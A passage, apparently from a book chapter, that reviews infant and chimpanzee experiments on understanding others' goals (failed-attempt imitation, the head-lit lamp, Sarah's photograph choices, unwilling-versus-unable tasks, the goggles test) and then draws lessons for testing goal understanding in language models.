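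The infants' first actions seemed to be even stronger evidence against Meltzoff's reading. An infant who knows what the adult was trying to do should presumably do it straight away. Infants usually did so after a full demonstration, but after a failed attempt they more often did something else first. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that the infants were exploring the objects and discovering the target act as they went.

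This study exposes a gap in the original controls, but it doesn't show that the lean account is right. Infants who see the loop on the prong are shown the end state. Infants who watched the failed attempts never saw it, so they must have arrived at the target act in some other way, even if they produced it equally often. The spatial-contiguity condition has a different problem, because a person who holds a loop a centimetre from a prong for ten seconds looks very much like someone about to hang it up. The researchers showed this display only once so that it would not resemble repeated trying, but they conceded that it unavoidably included part of the target act. If the display revealed the goal, Meltzoff would also expect infants to do as well after it as after a failed attempt.

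With ten infants in a group, a finding of "no difference" is also compatible with a wide range of true differences. For the 19-month-olds, failed attempts led to 6 percentage points more target acts than the start and end states did, with a rough 95 per cent confidence interval from 19 points fewer to 31 points more. The emulation-learning group did not differ significantly from the adult-manipulation group either, though the failed-attempt group did. The experiment with 17-month-olds had no baseline or adult-manipulation group, so it cannot show how much any of the weaker displays helped.

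The failed attempts also led children to produce the target act less often here than in Meltzoff's laboratory, where they did so in 80 per cent of trials. Huang and colleagues suggested that their stricter scoring, which counted near misses separately, might explain part of the difference, and that they might have staged the attempts differently. If the intended goal was harder to recognise in these attempts, the study was less likely to detect an effect of recognising it.

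The lean account has the most trouble with the dumbbell, which has no separate parts to bring together and looks the same after a failed pull as before. In Meltzoff's study, eight of ten children pulled it apart after seeing the adult's hand slip off, but hardly any did after seeing the machine's pincers slip off. An account based on object movements would have to explain why the machine's movements had so little effect.

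A 1999 study by Francesca Bellagamba and Michael Tomasello supports Meltzoff's claim at 18 months but not at 12. The 18-month-olds produced the target acts in 72 per cent of trials after seeing failed attempts, and did so less often after seeing only the end state. Huang and colleagues replied that infants who saw only the end state had less to learn from, because they had not seen the starting state. The 12-month-olds seldom produced the target acts after failed attempts. Infants of that age pass the tests with barriers and jumping circles, so this result does not show that they see no goals. The failed-attempt task may be too hard for them because they must both infer an unseen result and produce it.

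Much of the difficulty comes from using objects with one obvious purpose. *Two-year-old children copy more reliably and more often than nonhuman great apes* (Tennie, Greve and colleagues, 2010) used puzzle boxes that opened in two ways. In one, a sticker lay behind a small transparent door that a child could either slide along a track or lift like a trapdoor. Different children saw different methods. The experimenters also rigged copies of the boxes so that an adult could try one method convincingly and fail. Other groups saw only the end state or no demonstration. If children who saw someone try to lift the door lifted it more often than children who saw someone try to slide it, the door's shape could not explain the difference, because it was the same for everyone.

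The 74 two-year-olds copied actions, goals and results from their first trial with a box. They were six months older than Meltzoff's children, so the finding does not show what the 18-month-olds were doing in 1995. The design also does not rule out stimulus enhancement, since an attempt to lift a door draws attention to the edge being lifted. But it does rule out the explanation that children's responses depend on the object alone, because the same object has two right answers.

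### "There!" and "Woops!"

If children care about what an adult meant to do, they should be less likely to copy accidents. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998), in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, tested this with twenty infants. An adult performed two actions on an object, which were followed by an interesting result. She marked some actions as intended by saying "There!" and others as accidental by saying "Woops!". The infant then had a turn at producing the result. Infants copied almost twice as many intended actions as accidental ones.

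The comparison counts against the two simplest explanations of imitation, which are that infants copy whatever comes before an interesting result and that they copy anything an adult does. Under either explanation, infants would have copied both kinds of action equally.

Infants could tell the accidental actions from the intended ones only by the adult's voice, so the experiment cannot separate an understanding of accidents from a learned association with the word "woops". By fourteen months most infants have heard the word many times, usually when something has spilled or fallen over. They could have learned that it goes with things not worth doing, as they learn that "no" does, without thinking about what the speaker had meant to happen.

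Researchers later gave a version of the task to autistic children, who tended to copy everything the adult did, including accidents. Young children without autism mostly produced only the intended action. Cronbach and Meehl would look for this sort of group difference when validating a test, but it would also appear if the autistic children took less notice of the adult's tone of voice.

### A lamp lit with the head

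Meltzoff also ran a 1988 study that led to a long debate about infant imitation. An adult leaned forward and switched on a light-box by touching it with her forehead. A week later, two-thirds of the 14-month-olds who had watched did the same, and none of the infants in a control group did. The copying is surprising because a hand would work just as well.

György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király proposed in 2002 that the infants copied the adult because she used her head even though her hands were free, so they inferred that using the head must have some advantage. If her hands had been busy, that would have explained why she used her head, and infants whose own hands were free would have had no reason to copy her. To test this, the researchers had the adult pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands for some infants, while for others her hands were free.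 A week later, 69 per cent of the infants who had seen free hands used their heads, against 21 per cent of those who had seen occupied hands. The groups had only 13 and 14 infants, but the difference was large.

The infants already knew the outcome, because they had seen the light come on. The task measures whether they relate the adult's choice of method to her situation, the same principle of rational action that the jumping circle tests. Every infant in both groups also touched the lamp with a hand at some point, so those who used their heads did so in addition to an easier method they knew.

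Markus Paulus and three colleagues, including Bekkering, later offered an explanation based on posture. A 14-month-old who bends down to a table has to lean on both hands. When the adult's hands were free, they rested on the table as the infant's would need to, and the researchers proposed that this match helped the infant call up the movement. There was no match when she held the blanket. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* describes three conditions they added. The adult's hands hung free beneath a blanket fastened with a large button, were held up in the air, or stayed on the table with a ball in each.

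Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, thought the answer was simpler. A woman tightly wrapped in a blanket is a strange sight, and an infant who is staring at the blanket may not take in what she does with her head. They repeated the original conditions with 14 infants in each and got similar results. In a further condition, the adult wrapped herself up five minutes earlier and played with the infant by kicking a ball, so that by the time she lit the lamp the blanket was no longer a novelty. In another, her hands were free but two red smiley faces stood on the table beside her. The three accounts make different predictions about how many infants should use their heads:

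| The adult's hands | Rational choice | Matching posture | Distraction | Infants who used their heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, on the table | Many | Many | Many | 71% |
| Holding the blanket | Few | Few | Few | 29% |
| Free, under a buttoned blanket | Many | Few | Few | Few |
| Free, up in the air | Many | Few | Few | Few |
| On the table, holding balls | Few | Many | Many | Many |
| Holding a blanket the infant is used to | Few | Few | Many | 73% |
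| Free, with smiley faces on the table | Many | Many | Few | 53% |

The rational account correctly predicts the results of the two original conditions but predicts later results poorly. In one later condition, infants played for five minutes with an adult who kicked the ball because she could not use her hands. This should have made it more obvious that her hands were occupied, but 11 of 15 infants still copied the head touch. The posture account also fails in this condition, because the adult's hands were far from the table.

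Distraction fits the results best, but part of the support for it is weak. Beisert and colleagues explained the button, raised-hands and balls conditions after the results were in, when it is easy to decide what must have been distracting. Their own smiley-face condition was a proper test, but its result was unclear because the 53 per cent rate of copying the head touch did not differ significantly from the rate in either original group. The scoring was also generous, since an infant's head only had to come within ten centimetres of the lamp to count.

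Some evidence still favours the rational account. Twelve-month-olds showed the original pattern in a different version, where a barrier sometimes left the adult no choice of method and there was no blanket to draw the infants' attention. Beisert and colleagues suspected that attention might explain such versions too, partly because researchers have reported the same pattern in dogs. For now, the lamp task is a poor choice for anyone who wants a validated measure of goal understanding. Barrier tests based on looking time measure much the same ability and have better evidence for their validity.

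### Unwilling, unable, or in need of help

Infants' reactions to an adult can also show how they interpret her behaviour. In a 2005 study by Tanya Behne and three colleagues, a woman handed toys to infants seated across from her, but sometimes did not hand one over. In some cases she was unwilling, and teased the infant with the toy or played with it herself. In others she was unable to, for example because she dropped it by accident. Infants of nine, twelve and eighteen months were more impatient when she was unwilling, and reached for the toy or looked away more. Six-month-olds did not show this difference. Other researchers have given chimpanzees a similar test.

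The infant goes without the toy whether the person is unwilling or unable to hand it over, so disappointment alone should produce the same reaction in both cases. But teasing and dropping look different, and a toy that comes close and then retreats may be more annoying than one that rolls away, whatever the person intends. Testing several ways of being unwilling and unable makes it less likely that one irritating movement explains the difference in reactions. The result from six-month-olds also counts against that explanation, but only weakly, because infants that young may just be slower to show impatience.

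Helping is a more demanding response. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees*, tested 18-month-olds in ten situations in which an adult was having trouble. In one, he dropped a clothes peg while hanging towels and could not reach it. In the control condition, he threw the peg down on purpose. Children tended to pick it up only when he had dropped it by accident. He gave no reward or praise.

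According to *Children helping Strangers* (2007), a blog post on the study, 22 of the 24 children helped at least once. Toddlers often hand things to adults anyway, so it is stronger evidence that the children helped significantly more often than in the control condition in six of the ten situations. If there were no real effect, ten comparisons at the usual threshold would produce an average of one false positive in every two studies, so six are very unlikely to be luck.

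The other four situations are hard to interpret, since children also need to know how to help and, as Warneken and Tomasello point out, to want to. The successes also have a simpler explanation. The adult reaches for a peg they have dropped but not for one they have thrown away. A child who has learned to pass people the things they reach for would therefore pass only the dropped peg, without connecting it to hanging the towels. Situations without reaching are better evidence against this explanation.

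### Same outcome, different attempt

All these experiments keep the visible outcome the same and change what the adult was trying to do. The dumbbell stays in one piece after a failed pull and after a pointless push. The lamp lights up whether or not the adult's hands are free. The infant goes without the toy in both conditions, and the peg ends up on the floor in both. A child who responds only to outcomes will therefore behave the same way in both conditions, so evidence of goal understanding has to come from a difference in the child's behavior between them.

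A high score in one condition cannot show that a child understands a goal. *Human Toddlers' Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors Provide No Evidence* reports an experiment in which an adult whose hands were free hit a cup with her elbow. Infants the same age as those in Gergely's study hit it with their hands, and older children tried to use their elbows. The paper does not conclude that the older children inferred she had a reason for using her elbow, because the experiment had no condition in which something prevented her from using her hands. The older children might have tried to use their elbows even then.

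The size of the difference depends on the control condition. Huang's 19-month-olds produced target acts in 54 per cent of trials after failed attempts, 29 points more than after the adult manipulation but only 6 points more than after the start and end states. If the control is too loose, a child who has only noticed that beads fit into a cylinder gets credit for understanding the goal. A control that is too tight, such as a loop held right in front of its prong, can reveal the goal it is supposed to leave out, and then even a child who understands the goal perfectly will show no difference between conditions.

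Experimenters also cannot change an adult's goal without changing something the child can see or hear, such as a "Woops!", a blanket, a slipping hand or an arm reaching for a peg. Each of these cues can affect the child directly, so the strongest alternative explanation for each task is that the child responds to the cue without understanding the goal. Signalling the same goal in several unrelated ways helps, because a learned response to one signal will not carry over to the others.

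| Task | Measure | Critical contrast | Strongest lean rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | Whether the child performs the act the adult did not complete | Failed attempt against handling of the same objects with no attempt | The objects and their movements suggest the act |
| Failed attempt on a box that opens in two ways | Which way the child opens it | An attempt at one method against an attempt at the other | The attempt draws attention to one part of the box |
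| Accidental and intended acts | Which actions the child copies | Actions marked "There!" against actions marked "Woops!" | A learned response to the words or the tone of voice |
| Lamp lit with the head | Whether the child uses its head | Adult's hands free against hands occupied | The blanket distracts the child from the head action |
| Unwilling or unable adult | Impatience, such as reaching or looking away | Adult keeps the toy against adult fails to hand it over | Teasing movements are more annoying to watch |
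| Helping | Whether the child fetches the object or solves the problem | Object dropped by accident against object thrown down on purpose | A habit of passing people what they reach for |

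## Rich and lean readings of the same success in chimpanzees

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin known as Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof, and a committee that watched him could find no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans was usually right when he could see the questioner and the questioner knew the answer, and usually wrong otherwise. Pfungst noticed that questioners unknowingly leaned forward a little when Hans began to tap and straightened up when he reached the right number. Hans had learned to stop when they straightened up, so his correct answers measured how well he watched people, not his arithmetic.

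Keeping the questioner out of sight rules out the lean interpretation that an animal succeeded by following the questioner's hints. Other lean interpretations can remain possible, as psychologists found when they asked whether a chimpanzee could tell what a person was trying to do.

### Sarah and the photographs

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. Later researchers applied the term mostly to tests of belief, but the original experiment tested goal understanding. Its only subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had learned a simplified visual language and watched a lot of television.

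Sarah saw four thirty-second films of a man in a cage trying to get some bananas. The bananas hung from the ceiling, lay outside the bars, lay outside but blocked by a box, or lay outside but blocked by a box loaded with cement blocks. The trainer froze each film near the end, gave Sarah two photographs in a cardboard box and left the room. One photograph showed the man doing what would solve his problem, such as stepping onto a box or reaching out with a rod. Sarah put her choice beside the television and rang a bell, and the trainer came back and told her whether she was right. Because he was out of the room while she chose, she could not read the answer from him as Hans would have done.

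She saw each film six times and chose correctly on 21 of the 24 trials. All three errors came on her first three viewings of the film with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff suggested that an animal as strong as a chimpanzee may not see why anyone would unload a box before moving it.

Someone who guessed would get 21 or more right about once in seven thousand attempts. But that figure assumes the trials were independent, and Sarah heard whether her first choice on each film was correct before she made the later ones. Her first choices were right on three of the four films, and a guesser would do at least that well nearly a third of the time. She made no errors on a second set of four films, which brings her first choices to seven out of eight. A guesser would do at least that well about one time in 28. This is respectable evidence that she was not guessing, but it is much weaker than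 the score of 21 suggests.

Premack and Woodruff spent most of their article on how Sarah might have done it. One possibility was physical matching, in which she picked the photograph that looked most like the film. They had guarded against this by putting the same objects into every scene. The second set of films controlled for matching more strictly. A man tried to get out of a locked cage, shivered beside a heater that had gone out, tried to play an unplugged phonograph, or tried to wash a floor with a hose not attached to the tap. Sarah chose a key for the cage and a burning paper wick for the heater, neither of which resembles the man's predicament. The researchers admitted that the plugged-in cord and the attached hose did resemble things in their films. Sarah then had to choose between versions of the same object: a key that was intact, twisted or broken, or a wick that was unlit,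 burning or burnt out. She made one error in eight choices, a twisted key, and the researchers attributed it to the small size of the prints.

Another possibility, which they called empathy, was that Sarah put herself in the man's place and chose what she would do there. In that case her choices should not depend on who the man was. They filmed similar problems with Keith, her favourite trainer, and with an acquaintance they called Bill, for whom she showed no affection. Each photograph now showed either a solution or a mishap, such as the man tripping on the box or lying on the floor under the cement blocks. Sarah chose the solution all eight times for Keith, but twice for Bill.

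She might have liked certain pictures of Bill in trouble. To check, the researchers added a third photograph to each trial, showing a mishap that belonged to a different problem. She then chose seven mishaps for Bill, three of them irrelevant to the film, so some of the pictures did appeal to her regardless of the problem shown. The researchers counted how often she had picked each mishap and offered her only those she had picked about equally often. In twelve more trials with Bill, she chose the relevant mishap nine times, the irrelevant one once and the solution twice.

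| Explanation | How Sarah would choose | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical matching | The photograph that looks most like the film | Same objects in every scene; keys and wicks in different states | She still chose correctly |
| Empathy | What she would do in the man's place | A liked and a disliked actor | Her choices depended on the actor |
| Liking for a picture | Her favourite photograph | Mishaps from other problems, matched for popularity | She mostly chose the relevant mishap |
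| Association | The usual next step in a familiar sequence | None that settled it | Open |
| Theory of mind | What would serve the man's purpose, given what he knows | All of the above | Consistent, but not the only explanation left |

The results for Bill also raise a problem with scoring. Premack and Woodruff pointed out that Sarah might have been answering any of three questions: what the man would do, what he should do, or what she would like to see him do. An evaluator who assumed she was answering the first question would have scored her at two out of eight with Bill and concluded that she did not understand his goal. But she may well have needed to understand the man's problem to pick the mishap that fit it.

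Empathy is a weak rival to goal understanding as an explanation of the chimpanzee's success. As the researchers noted, a chimpanzee who puts herself in the man's place has already worked out that he wants the bananas, though she assumes nothing about what he knows. Association is the main rival because it could explain her success even if she had no grasp of the man's purpose.

### Completing a familiar sequence

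On the associationist account, Sarah recognised the beginning of a sequence she had seen before and chose the picture that completed it. Premack and Woodruff took this account seriously. Sarah had climbed on things to reach the ceiling of her own cage. Although she had never lit the heater, plugged in the phonograph or attached the hose herself, and nobody had drawn her attention to the separate steps, she had watched trainers do these jobs for years.

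In a commentary printed with the article, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and two colleagues argued that Sarah could have paired objects she had learned to associate, such as a key and a lock, without considering what the actor wanted. Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, makes the same objection and adds that Sarah was a single, language-trained animal.

Premack and Woodruff replied that association has trouble explaining how an animal handles anything new. An associationist must say that the animal generalises from similar cases, but nobody can explain by similarity alone how people understand sentences they have never heard. Speakers must have learned rules that generate the sentences. Premack and Woodruff conceded that problem-solving is less well defined than grammar, so they could not rule out generalisation in Sarah's case. They also thought the two accounts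 were compatible, because they supposed that everyone relies on associations in familiar situations and needs a theory only in new ones.

The associationist account is an obvious possibility for a language model, which is first trained to continue sequences. Stories in which a prisoner rattles the bars often mention a key soon afterwards. A model trained on thousands of these stories can supply the key by continuing a familiar sequence, as Sarah may have done.

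But "it completes the sequence" describes what a model was trained to do without explaining how the model does it. The same training could also produce goal inference, because working out what a character wants is a good way to predict the next line of a story. The lean account is a real rival only if it is more specific, for example if it claims that the model picks whatever most often follows similar passages. The two accounts then predict different answers when the usual ending does not suit the agent's goal. Suppose the man has shut himself in the cage because a lion is loose in the yard, and the padlock has come undone. The usual ending has him getting out, but his goal requires him to fasten the lock. In Sarah's original films, the familiar next step always served the actor's goal, so the films could not distinguish the two accounts.

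### Unwilling or unable

The evidence on apes was mostly discouraging for the next twenty years. In one experiment, chimpanzees showed no preference between a person who had spilled their juice by accident and one who had poured it onto the floor on purpose. When Tomasello and Josep Call surveyed the field in 1997, they found no solid evidence that any nonhuman primate understood the mental states of others.

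Both changed their minds, partly because of an experiment that Call, Hare and colleagues published in 2004 in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*. Behne, Carpenter and colleagues used the same idea in a toy-giving test for infants, published the next year in *Unwilling versus unable*. In the chimpanzee experiment, a person passed food to a chimpanzee through a hole in a transparent panel, and on some trials failed to deliver it. Sometimes he was unwilling, and stared at the food, ate it himself, or teased the chimpanzee by holding it out and snatching it back. The researchers matched each of these with two versions in which he was unable to give the food, keeping his gaze and the food's movement as similar as possible. For example, they matched the teasing with one version in which he clumsily dropped the food and it rolled back to him, and another in which he tried to push it through a hole that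 was too small or blocked.

Varying how the actions looked in this way improved on Sarah's films, because the unwilling actions share no single irritating movement. Tomasello reports that the chimpanzees grew frustrated or impatient at the unwilling actions and waited patiently through the others.

The details are less tidy. Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *Unwilling or unable?*, summarise the comparisons for the twelve chimpanzees as follows:

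| Measure | Teasing against clumsy | Teasing against blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Begging and assertive behaviour | No significant difference | More when teasing |
| Leaving the testing station | Sooner when teasing | No significant difference |

Each measure distinguished teasing from one kind of inability but not the other. With twelve animals, the study may have been too small to detect a difference in the other case. Alternatively, leaving may depend on how likely the chimpanzee thinks it is to get the food. A chimpanzee who understands that the person wants to hand over a grape should still give up if the hole is blocked.

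Researchers have since tried the task on capuchins, macaques, horses, grey parrots and dogs. All of them reacted differently to an unwilling person than to an unable one, but the form of the reaction varied. Chimpanzees begged more from someone who was teasing them than from someone whose way was blocked. In *Correction*, a revised analysis of their work on Tonkean macaques, Canteloup and Meunier (2019) report that the monkeys grabbed at the food more when the person was unwilling, but begged more when the person was unable or distracted. If either more or less begging can count as impatience, depending on the species, researchers need to decide in advance which they expect.

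Völter and colleagues did so for dogs, testing 96 of them in two experiments. As predicted, the dogs stayed away from the person for longer, and sat or lay down more, when she teased them than when she dropped the food. But on some measures, such as how often the dogs went back to their owners, the blocked hole affected them even more than teasing did.

In the second experiment, one woman did the teasing and another did the dropping, and the dogs could then approach either of them. About half went first to the clumsy one, and the dogs did not prefer the bowl she pointed to. A dog that thought one of the women was willing to feed it might be expected to favour her, although the lack of preference could have other causes. Völter and colleagues conclude only that dogs act as if they understand the intentions. Pet dogs often get to eat what people drop, but they are usually not allowed to have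 food that someone whips away.

A better way to rule out such associations is to keep the person's behaviour identical at the moment of the test and change only what came before. Tomasello describes two experiments of this kind. In the first, apes watched a person twirl a piece of metal on top of a box of food. Some had seen him fiddle with the latches of other boxes and open them, while others had seen him fiddle with latches and then take food from his pocket. The apes that had seen him open boxes tended to wait longer. In the second, a man who was feeding a chimpanzee stood up and turned towards another bucket of food, and the chimpanzee normally rushed there ahead of him. If a walkie-talkie had just called from that direction, or someone had thrown him a clipboard that landed short, the chimpanzee stayed where it was for longer.

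These experiments come closer to measuring goal understanding, as defined at the outset, than the unwilling-or-unable task does, because the same movement has different goals in different situations. But lean explanations are still possible. The apes in the first experiment had learned minutes earlier whether fiddling leads to an open box, so they could have been completing a familiar sequence, as Sarah might have. A squawking walkie-talkie or a flying clipboard might also make a chimpanzee pause, whatever it thinks the man will do.

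### One explanation or many rules

In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (2008), Call and Tomasello listed ten kinds of study in which chimpanzees responded to what a person was trying to do. Chimpanzees handed people things they were reaching for, punished a thief but not a bystander who ended up with the stolen food, and copied intended actions more than accidents. They accepted that a sceptic could explain almost any one of these results with a rule about behaviour, but thought it implausible that each result had a different rule behind it, especially without any evidence that the chimpanzees had learned the rules. They concluded that chimpanzees understand goals and perceptions, but probably not false beliefs.

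They gave special weight to three studies of imitation, arguing that an animal can't use a rule that predicts what someone will do next to decide what to copy. But one of the three is a version of the infant study in which an adult lights a lamp with her head. Chimpanzees were less likely to copy a person who used a foot because his hands were full than one who used it by choice. The results with infants now look more like distraction than reasoning, and the heavy bucket the man carried could have distracted the chimpanzees too. The imitation studies also relied on a handful of chimpanzees raised by people.

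Cecilia Heyes had already objected to this style of argument in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (1998). She asked of every experiment whether the animals could reliably do what it tested, and whether doing so would show a theory of mind. Ten studies that each fail the second test do not together show a theory of mind. Studies converge on a conclusion only if they rest on independent assumptions and favour that conclusion over its rivals. Heyes thought that chance, associative learning or inferences about observable things could explain every positive result to date.

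Still, the results taken together give some support to the rich reading. An expectation that people act efficiently towards outcomes would explain the apes' behaviour in most of these tasks, while each lean explanation covers only one or two. The same argument supported the rich reading of the infant tests with barriers and jumping circles, but it is weaker for apes because fewer of their experiments vary the agent's situation.

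### The logical problem

Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk thought that more experiments of the same kind would never settle the matter. In *Chimpanzee minds* (2003), they credit chimpanzees with a good deal of intelligence. In their view, a chimpanzee that sees others bristle and purse their lips forms the concept of a threat display and uses it to predict what will happen, so it does not have to memorise each instance. They call such a concept a behavioural abstraction, and they ask what the animal would gain by also thinking about minds.

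In experiments on food competition, a low-ranking chimpanzee is less likely to go for hidden food if a dominant one watched the experimenter hide it. If a different dominant then replaces the first, the subordinate is more likely to go for the food. Brian Hare, Call and Tomasello took this to mean that the subordinate knows which rival knows where the food is. Povinelli and Vonk answer that it could simply reason that the first dominant will go for the food because it was there, facing the food, and that the second won't because it wasn't there.

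Philosophers call this the logical problem. An animal cannot observe a mental state, so it has to infer one from something observable, such as a face turned towards the food. But any cue that would justify the inference could also be the "if" part of a rule that predicts the behaviour. The theory-of-mind explanation therefore needs both the behavioural abstraction and an inference about a mental state, and the inference isn't needed to explain the experimental results. Adding another condition only adds another cue, and Povinelli and Vonk predicted that "control will chase control with no end in sight".

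The problem applies to goals as well as to knowledge. In one of the studies Tomasello reviews, apes saw a person bang and bite one plastic egg and handle another without interest, and they chose the first. They may have understood that the person wanted to get inside it, or they may have used a rule that people bang and bite things with food in them.

This problem is less serious for goals, though, because understanding a goal does not require attributing a mind. Suppose a sceptic explains an ape's success by increasingly general rules, ending with the rule that agents take the most efficient available means to an outcome. That rule relates an action, an outcome and the circumstances, and it predicts what an agent will do behind a barrier the ape has never seen before. It is a behavioural abstraction, and it is also what Csibra and Gergely mean by the teleological stance. The sceptic and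 the believer then agree that the ape understands the goal, but still disagree about whether it thinks the agent wants the outcome. Narrower rules, such as the one about banging and biting, make different predictions in new situations, so an experiment can test them.

### The goggles test

Povinelli and Vonk thought the logical problem might be solvable. Adapting a suggestion by Heyes, they imagined a chimpanzee who puts two buckets over her head and finds that she can see through the blue one but not the red one. She then meets two people, one wearing each bucket, and can beg from either. She has never watched anyone wearing these buckets, so she has no rule about how people in red or blue buckets behave. If she begs from the person in blue, she has presumably used her own experience to work out who can see her. Later versions used goggles or masks, and the design became known as the goggles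 test.

Eighteen-month-old children have passed versions of the goggles test. Chimpanzees failed an early version with buckets, and *The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) reported mixed results. In its first experiment, 25 chimpanzees looked at objects through masks that were either opaque or made of see-through mesh. A person then held a mask to her face and turned towards a toy. The chimpanzees looked in the direction she was facing in about 60 per cent of trials, whether or not they had been able to see through that kind of mask.

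In the second experiment, chimpanzees could steal food from one of two boxes while a person sat opposite, ready to pull it away if she saw a hand. One box had an opaque lid. The other had a screen for a lid, which the chimpanzees had looked through when it was tilted up. When it was closed, the person could see through it but the chimpanzees could not. The eighteen chimpanzees chose the opaque box significantly more often than chance, and showed no preference in a similar choice when the person was out of the room.

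The effect was tiny, with the chimpanzees picking the opaque box about 56 per cent of the time, or one or two more times in 24 trials than expected by chance. In training, when they only had to steal from the side the person was turned away from, they had been right at least 83 per cent of the time. They also did no better with a fully transparent lid than with the screen, although the transparent lid should have been easier. Karg and colleagues thought the task might be at the limit of what chimpanzees can do.

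In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined the method with a false-belief test in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. They showed 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a cloth barrier that was either opaque or see-through from close up, though both looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched the same film. An actor saw someone in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes, then went behind the barrier. The costumed character moved the object to the other box, then took it out and left with it. The actor came back and reached ambiguously between the boxes.

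If the apes thought the barrier had blocked his view, they should have expected him to search where he last saw the object. The apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque looked more at that box during the six seconds of reaching, and the others showed no such bias. However, only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during the reach, and the two groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. The 2024 study *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* suggests that the ability to use their own experience this way is not widespread among animals that watch people closely.

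Even a clear pass would not satisfy everyone. The philosopher Robert Lurz and others have argued that an animal could pass by learning only whether the barrier blocks a straight line between an eye and an object, then applying a rule it already has about what agents do when that line is clear. Kano and colleagues admit that this explanation is possible, but reply that it is not the simple behaviour rule that sceptics first proposed, since the apes saw identical actions and still expected different things.

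Researchers disagree about how much progress they have made. Heyes (2015) saw no consensus after 35 years, and recommended the goggles method along with tests on inanimate objects and on species unlikely to read minds. Seven years later, Tomasello described a general consensus among animal cognition researchers that great apes understand others as agents with goals and perceptions. Vonk (2020) wrote that rich readings had become more widely accepted, though some researchers remained sceptical. Povinelli, looking back at his work from twenty years earlier, wrote that his hope of detecting higher-order thinking in animals by experiment needed "considerable dampening".

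### Morgan's canon

Sceptics have often appealed to Morgan's canon, which the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan laid down in 1894. Under this rule, researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. The rule would settle many of these disputes in favour of the lean reading without further experiments, so it matters whether it is sound.

The primatologist Frans de Waal thought the lean reading overlooked evolution. If two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest explanation is that they inherited the same mental process, and he called the refusal to consider this "anthropodenial". Povinelli and Vonk accept that humans and chimpanzees are closely related but reject this inference, because a new ability can appear on one branch of a family. Some bats, for example, echolocate while their closest living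 relatives do not. They add that human bodies have changed far more than those of chimpanzees since the two lineages split, and ask why human minds should have stayed the same.

Morgan's canon ranks mental faculties from low to high and favors explanations that use the lower ones. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, pointed out that this differs from favoring simple theories, since a "low" explanation may need dozens of separate associations where a "high" one needs a single principle. Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss questioned whether denying that an animal has a mental ability is the safe default. Wrongly denying an ability is also an error, and they saw no general reason to consider it a smaller one than wrongly granting it.

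Cameron Buckner argues that researchers tend to compare animals with an idealised picture of human thought, a mistake he calls "anthropofabulation", and then find that the animals fall short. People often take shortcuts too. In the maze experiment by Baker and colleagues, a crude rule based on the dot's latest move predicted adults' judgments about its goal almost perfectly, but nobody concluded that adults cannot understand goals.

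These criticisms are persuasive against using Morgan's canon to decide between explanations. The canon is still useful as advice to write down the lean explanation before claiming the rich one, because a researcher who has done so can look for a condition in which the two predict different behavior. Until evidence separates them, the question remains open, and whether it would be worse to wrongly accept the rich explanation or the lean one depends on what someone plans to do with the answer.

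### What carries over to language models

Several warnings from the ape dispute apply to models with little change. Like the people who questioned Hans, an item writer who knows the answer can leak it, for instance by describing the right option more carefully than the others. Models, like Sarah, can prefer some answers for reasons unrelated to the question. An evaluator can easily avoid one of Sarah's problems by starting a fresh session for every item and never telling the model whether it was right. The evaluator can also ask a model directly what the agent will do, should do or wants to do.

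The logical problem is worse in text. Sarah watched a film of a man jumping under some bananas. A written version is likely to say that he was "struggling to reach" them, and whoever wrote that has already inferred his goal. Premack and Woodruff imagined a strict observer who would say only that the bananas are above the man's head, that he is jumping up and down, and that he extends his arm in their direction. A model would still have to infer the goal from that description, whereas with "struggling to reach" it may only need to know what "reach" means.

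Call and Tomasello's best argument is that chimpanzees were unlikely to have learned a separate rule for each experiment, because nobody could identify the experience that would have taught it. This argument does not transfer to language models. They are trained on an immense number of accounts of people who drop things, fail to open boxes, tease and apologise, and many of these accounts also state what the person wanted. The training text very probably contains enough to learn the required rules, along with reports of the experiments themselves. Ten successes on ten published tasks are therefore much weaker evidence of goal understanding in a model than in a chimpanzee.

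Human descriptions of goals also make the rich interpretation more plausible, because a system might learn from them what goals are and how they explain actions. Children hear a lot of talk about what people want, and nobody treats that as a reason to deny that they understand goals. So the abundance of goal descriptions in the training text cannot show which interpretation is correct. A model's responses to an agent and a situation unlike those in the text are more informative.

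The goggles test has no straightforward equivalent for a text-only model. The test relied on the ape's own experience of looking through the barrier to supply information that no observed behaviour could. Telling a model in a prompt that the cloth is see-through from close up gives it the relevant fact in words, which it can combine with what it learned about cloth and curtains in training. One part of the design is still worth borrowing, the use of a cue that has no meaning until the test establishes one.

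De Waal's argument from kinship does not apply to language models either, because a model and a person have no common ancestor from which both could have inherited a way of understanding goals. A model resembles people because it was trained on what they wrote, which makes similar answers likely whether or not similar processes produce them.

Simplicity is the hardest criterion to apply. For an animal, an explanation based on learned associations counts as lean because even simple nervous systems can learn them, though the animal has to experience the relevant events. For a large neural network, storing a million specific patterns may be easy, while learning a short general procedure for working out goals may be hard. Or the reverse may be true, because a procedure that handles a million cases takes less room than a list of them. Nobody has a scale of higher and lower faculties for such a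 system, and the order that seems natural for horses and chimpanzees may be wrong for it.

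## Giving unlike subjects a fair test

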